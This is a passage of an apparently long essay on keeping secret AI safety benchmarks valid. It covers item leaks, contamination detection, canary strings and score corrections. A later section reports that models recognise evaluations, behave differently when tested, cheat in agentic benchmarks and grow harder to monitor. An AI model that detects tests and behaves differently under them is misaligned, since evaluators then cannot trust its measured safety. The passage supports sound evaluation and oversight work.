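Another cryptographic method, secure multi-party computation, lets the two sides' computers exchange scrambled data and jointly calculate the result without either side seeing the other's secret. Rajore and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Each item took 12.3 seconds instead of 0.05, and 5,153 items required about 199,000 gigabytes of traffic. The fast versions also assume that both sides follow the procedure. In a secure enclave, the same items took only 1% longer than usual, so attestation is the more practical choice for now.

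Proving only the scoring takes much less computation. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool that proves that a standard measure such as F1 follows from a model's hidden outputs. The tool doesn't run the model, so it can't show where the outputs came from. An auditor could similarly prove that exactly 23 of its 400 committed marks say "unsafe", but readers are more likely to doubt the marks than the count. If an AI judge assigned the marks, proving its verdicts means running another language model inside the proof, which takes the same prohibitive amount of computation.

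### Whether the test deserves its name

A secret test can measure the wrong thing even with a valid commitment, a faultless sample and a perfect proof. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests. One of its tasks is meant to test simple deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of.

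The researchers grouped 1,000 of these items by which models got them right. The items fell into three groups that closely matched the correct answers. Those with the answer "sheep" formed one group, nearly all the "wolf" items formed another, and "mouse" and "cat" shared the third. The animals shouldn't have mattered if the task measured only deduction, so the scores partly reflected which animal a model tends to name as frightening.

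Nothing is wrong with the item about Emily or any other item of its kind, so a reader could study a sample of 40 without finding the problem. A second auditor who read all 1,000 items would probably miss it too, unless they also compared the answers of many models.

An auditor can make such comparisons in private and publish what it finds. One useful figure is an item's discrimination, the correlation between models' scores on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. If strong models do no better on an item than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong or the wording ambiguous. An analysis of results from 72 models found poor discrimination in some items of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, even though experts had reviewed them. An auditor that has tested only five models can't learn much this way.

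Most auditors, then, have to rely on a published design and on experts in the subject to show that a test measures what it is named for. A virologist can judge whether the questions resemble problems that come up in a laboratory, while a cryptographer can confirm only that nobody has swapped them. It helps if the experts write down what they think the questions measure before they see any scores, and if the auditor publishes their disagreements as well as their approval.

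### The case for publishing every item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that items, test conditions, replies and marks should be public by default, so that auditors don't have to devise substitutes for openness. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built an archive of more than 10.7 million replies by 444 models to over 160,000 items. The bAbI analysis used data from this archive.

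Burnell (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, makes a similar case with a system that classified faces as male or female. It was right 90% of the time overall, but it misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A table by sex and skin type would have exposed this bias, but someone had to think of making it. With the full results, outsiders can try breakdowns the auditor didn't think of. Burnell cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their results in full.

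The obvious objection to publishing test items is that they can end up in training data. According to the 2026 paper, developers can filter out known items, and outsiders can more easily catch a developer that doesn't. The second claim is right, because researchers could catch ERNIE-5.5-Flash reciting HumanEval only because HumanEval is public. But the same case is strong evidence against relying on developers to filter, since anyone could have filtered out those problems. Filters can also miss paraphrases, and they don't make dangerous items safe to publish.

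A second, weaker objection is the extra work. The replies already exist once the test is over, so most of the effort goes into checking and formatting them.

Both works allow exceptions. Burnell accepts that privacy or practical constraints sometimes rule out publishing full results. The 2026 paper allows held-out sets, access for verified researchers, and release after a fixed delay. An auditor who keeps live items secret, shows them to a second auditor and publishes them on retirement would meet most of that paper's requirements. The remaining disagreement is over who has to give reasons. If publication is the default, an auditor has to justify each kind of item it withholds and say when the reason will lapse. That is fair, and for ordinary items most auditors could do so by giving the date when secrecy will no longer be needed.

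## Keeping the test usable after publication

An auditor can set a date for releasing an item only if it knows how long the item will stay useful, and that depends mostly on who has already seen it. The auditor therefore needs an exposure log, with an entry for every time an item left its hands. Four lines from the log of a 400-prompt chatbot test might read:

| Item | Sent to | Shown to | Quoted in | Decision |
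|---|---|---|---|---|
| 017 | Three developers, one of which keeps prompts for 30 days | Nobody | Nowhere | Keep for one more year |
| 112 | Three developers | The second auditor | Nowhere | Keep for one more year |
| 208 | Two developers | One developer, to settle a disputed mark | Nowhere | Retire now |
| 341 | One developer | Nobody | The public report | Retire now |

The log should also list the sources each item's writer used, because an item can stop being a valid test even if it never leaks. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways a model can get an answer it should have worked out. It may have trained on the item itself, on the document the writer drew on, on later news that settled the question, or on so many items of the same pattern that it can answer a new one without reasoning. It may also find the answer during the test, such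 as on the web. Keeping items secret blocks only the first. A private genomics test based on published case reports is compromised from the start, since the reports are already in ordinary training data. Two outsiders checked 41 evaluation papers and developers' documents for the study and found none that dealt with all five, though they often disagreed about how to classify what they read.

The auditor should write a rule for retiring test items before it needs one. A sensible rule is to retire an item as soon as it appears in public, when a developer learns how the auditor marked it, when its source or outcome becomes public, or after a fixed number of years. The auditor should choose any other items to retire at random, because retiring only those that every model passes makes the test harder each year.

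If items last four years, a 400-item test needs 100 new ones a year, plus spares in case of a leak. Spares cost less to write when the test is built than afterwards. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends picking a random share of the items at that point and keeping them apart as a matched twin. Because the split is random, the twin is about as hard as the test. Nobody can be sure that a twin written later matches.

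### ARC's yearly versions

ARC Prize replaces whole tests instead of single items. Its yearly pace is recent, since the first set of ARC puzzles came out in 2019 and the second in early 2025.

By the end of 2025, new puzzles of the same kind were no longer enough to keep ARC's test usable. ARC's testing software sends each grid to the model as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet when ARC tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had trained on plenty of ARC material. That colour code is public, so this doesn't suggest that any hidden task had leaked. They worry that the hidden tasks resemble the public ones so closely that a model can prepare for them without seeing any. They can't tell whether developers did this on purpose or how much it raised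 scores.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses small interactive games instead of grids. Changing the format is the most thorough way to renew a test, but nobody can convert a score on grids into a score on games. ARC lists a separate score for each version. That suits an organisation tracking the frontier, but an auditor who wants to know whether chatbots are getting safer from year to year needs comparable scores.

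### Anchor items

Anchor items are items that appear in both the old version of a test and the new one. Suppose an auditor keeps 100 of its 400 items as anchors and replaces the other 300. Last year's model scored 72%, and this year's scores 60% on the new version. The total alone can't show whether the model is weaker or the test is harder, but the anchors can:

| Case | 100 anchors | 300 other items | All 400 |
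|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model on the old version | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| This year's model, equally good, with harder new items | 72% | 56% | 60% |
| This year's model, weaker, with equally hard new items | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| This year's model, weaker, after the anchors leaked | 72% | 60% | 63% |

In the last row, the model would have passed 60 anchors on its own and passes 12 more because of the leak. An auditor who trusts the anchors would wrongly conclude that the model is as good as last year's and that the new items are 12 points harder. If the score is the share of safe replies, the leak has hidden a loss of safety.

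Anchors are also the items most likely to leak, since they have been in use the longest and have gone to the most companies. The auditor should never quote them, and should replace some in every version so that it can compare old anchors with newer ones. It also needs enough anchors to measure a change reliably. With 100 anchors, the drop from 72% to 60% has a standard error of up to 6.6 points, so even a drop that large could be partly chance.

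A safer way to link two versions of the test is for the auditor to keep a few old models with published weights, run both versions on them, and measure how much harder the new version is for each model. The auditor can do this on its own machines, so no test items are disclosed. This works less well once the old models fail nearly every item, so the auditor has to add newer models over time.

### Noticing a leak

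An auditor that publishes a random selection of its test items can compare a model's scores on the published and held-back items. ISED recommends using the held-back items as a control. If the gap widens in favour of the published items, models have probably trained on them. ARC watches for a narrowing gap, which can mean that models have trained on the held-back items.

When ARC Prize checks an entry from the public, it limits the gap between the two scores to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, three on ARC-AGI-2, and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the two sets are not always equally hard. With 120 tasks in each set, as in ARC-AGI-2, and scores near 50%, the gap can have a standard error of up to 6.5 points, so the three-point limit may well exclude some honest entries. Comparing scores also misses any leak that covers both sets equally.

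A gap can also come from difficulty. Anthropic tested how well its models find known software bugs, using 21 disclosed between 2016 and 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). To look for contamination, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the 10 bugs disclosed through 2024 and at most one of the 11 disclosed later. Nine of the bugs went unrecognised by every model. The newest model, Mythos 5.2, found five of those nine and 10 of the other 12. Opus 4.5, which recalled none of the 21, also had a gap, finding one of the nine and four of the 12. The unrecognised bugs were probably harder, and difficulty rather than memory may explain much of the gap for Mythos.

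The researchers also asked about bugs they had made up. Sonnet 5 "recalled" three real bugs, but it claimed to remember the invented ones about as often, so the three hits are weak evidence that it remembered anything. Any auditor who tests a model's recall should include invented items.

Other methods look for subtler traces than recitation. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) describes three:

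- Take the words in an item that the model finds least likely. If even those have a high probability, the model may have seen the item.
- Compare how likely the model finds the items in their original order and in shuffled orders. A preference for the original suggests that it trained on the file.
- Hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in.

The first two need the model's word probabilities, which an auditor testing a closed model may not get. They also work poorly when exposure is light. *Excess Separability* cites a detector that read a model's internal activity to tell seen items from unseen ones. It scored 54.0 when an item had appeared once in training and 51.9 when it had appeared twice, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Angulo and colleagues argue that outside probing can't prove an item is absent from a closed model's training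 data, so the truthful entry in a report is often "unknown".

Probing a closed model for a secret item sends the item to the developer again, so the auditor should do this only with items it is about to retire. If those items have leaked, the auditor can use the log to find which live items went to the same places.

### Canaries and half-random answers

A canary string is a unique marker, such as a long random code, that the auditor puts in its test files. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove the files that contain it. If a model later writes out the marker, it has probably trained on a file that contained it. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, has a canary string, but *Excess Separability* points out that several of the best-known public tests don't.

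*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes the main weakness of canaries, which is that they depend on developers knowing about and respecting them. A developer that wants to cheat can delete the marker and keep the items. Someone who retypes a question will lose the marker by accident. A developer's logs won't contain it either if the auditor puts it in its own files but not in the prompts. But a strange code at the end of a prompt is a good clue that the prompt is a test.

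*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they make decisions about people, puts a canary marker in every hidden item and in none of the public ones, so the public items can serve as a clean sample for measuring false alarms. But its public code repository also contains the marker, so a model could learn it without seeing a hidden item. An auditor can avoid this by keeping its markers secret. If it also gives each outside reviewer a copy with a different marker, the one a model recites would show whose copy leaked.

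*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (Ishida et al., 2025) proposes a way for an auditor to publish test items together with an answer key. Each item has several correct answers, and the key contains only one of them, chosen at random. For example, an item could ask the model to compute 17 + 25 and then add either 1 or 2. Both 43 and 44 are correct, and a coin toss decides which one goes in the key. On 400 such items, a perfect model that has never seen the key will match it about 200 times. It has only about a 2.6% chance of reaching 55% and practically no chance of reaching 60%, so a model that reaches 60% has almost certainly seen the key.

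The method detects cheating by strong models much more easily than by weak ones. A model that can solve 60% of the items should score 30%. It could memorise a third of the key and still score only about 53%, which is too low to be flagged. A careful cheat can also deliberately stay below the ceiling. The method makes honest scores less precise as well. For this model, the standard error of its estimated ability grows from about 2.4 points to 4.6. The method also needs questions whose answers can vary harmlessly, so it doesn't suit a safety test in which the right reply is always to refuse.

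### Published reports as training data

Audit reports and transcripts published on the web can enter the training data of later models. Even if they contain no test items still in use, they describe typical features of a test, such as an invented company, a file left unlocked, or an instruction that tempts the model to cheat. A model trained on many of them may recognise the next test and behave differently.

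There is some evidence that documents can have this effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model on invented documents about a world in which it writes a special marker whenever it believes it is in a test. The model took up the behaviour and reasoned at length about whether each prompt was a test. But the training recipe allowed for up to 330,000 documents, all written to teach this one habit. A few hundred audit reports scattered through a normal training set are a far weaker training signal. Gemini's use of ARC's colour code is a more natural example. The model recognised a published format from the numbers alone, though there is no sign that it behaved differently as a result.

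Models have become good at recognising tests. In one test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. According to the abstract of the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

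A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. In AISI's tests, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Anthropic has instead looked for signs of recognition in its models' internals. It found that awareness of a test had shaped the model's actions in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic doesn't estimate whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

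OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a test of whether agents heed warnings with the same models in similar real work. The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 points. Many had guessed its purpose wrongly. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they worked out that the test was about heeding warnings, compared with 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In a follow-up experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did.

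peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from a single added line, which cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The author calls the work very tentative. The line told the model that it was in a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", so it too gave away something about the purpose. If purpose matters this much, a published statement of what a test measures could help a model more than a published transcript. Readers need that statement, though, and the auditor shouldn't drop it on the strength of two early experiments.

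None of these figures shows that publication is the cause. OpenAI blames flaws in the tests, such as tools that give inconsistent replies, artificial data and obstacles that look planted, and says that stronger models notice them more easily. AISI found that making a simulated workplace more realistic substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. The models' training data was the same in both settings, so at least part of the recognition depends on how the test looks. Isolating the effect of publication would require training two otherwise identical models, one with published audit reports in its training data and one without, which none of these studies did.

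For now, simple precautions are enough. The auditor can put a canary string in every published transcript, offer long transcripts as downloads instead of web pages, and remove details that it reuses across tests, such as the name of the invented company. It should put most of its effort into making the next test more realistic.

### After a confirmed leak

Suppose 100 of the 400 prompts in a chatbot test turn up on a file-sharing site. The auditor should stop testing, use its log to find every item that was shared through the same channel, and withdraw them all, because whoever had some of the batch probably had the rest.

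Next, it recalculates past scores without the withdrawn items. It should do this for every model, including those that can't have seen the leak, so that the new figures are comparable. The correction could contain this table:

| Model | Training data collected | Unsafe replies as published | Without the leaked prompts | Effect of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before the leak | 6% | 6% | None |
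| B | After the leak | 3% | 4% | Probably looked safer than it is |
| C | Not known | 5% | 5% | Can't be ruled out |

Model B had seemed to fail half as often as Model A, and now seems to fail two thirds as often. Even 4% may be too low for Model B's failure rate, because practice on some items can raise scores on others of the same kind, as Spiesberger and colleagues found when they trained a model on half of a test. If Model B is still on sale, the auditor should test it again with items from the reserve.

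The old and new figures cover overlapping items, so the auditor has to check what readers can learn by subtracting one from the other. Here, readers can work out that Model B gave at most two unsafe replies to the leaked prompts. That does no harm, since the auditor won't use those prompts again. It would matter if the auditor had set aside a few items only because it suspected a leak, and hoped to use them again. The auditor should leave such items in the published score until it decides whether to retire them, and then remove any it retires with the next batch.

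The correction should also state when and how the leak happened, if the auditor knows. A model's knowledge of an item doesn't show who leaked it, and the developer may have collected it from the web without noticing. ARC's policy reserves penalties for people who break its rules, for example by targeting the hidden tasks. ARC may remove their results, announce the removal publicly and bar them, permanently if necessary. A developer that finds test items in its own logs and reports them should face nothing worse than a corrected score, because a harsher penalty would discourage others from reporting.
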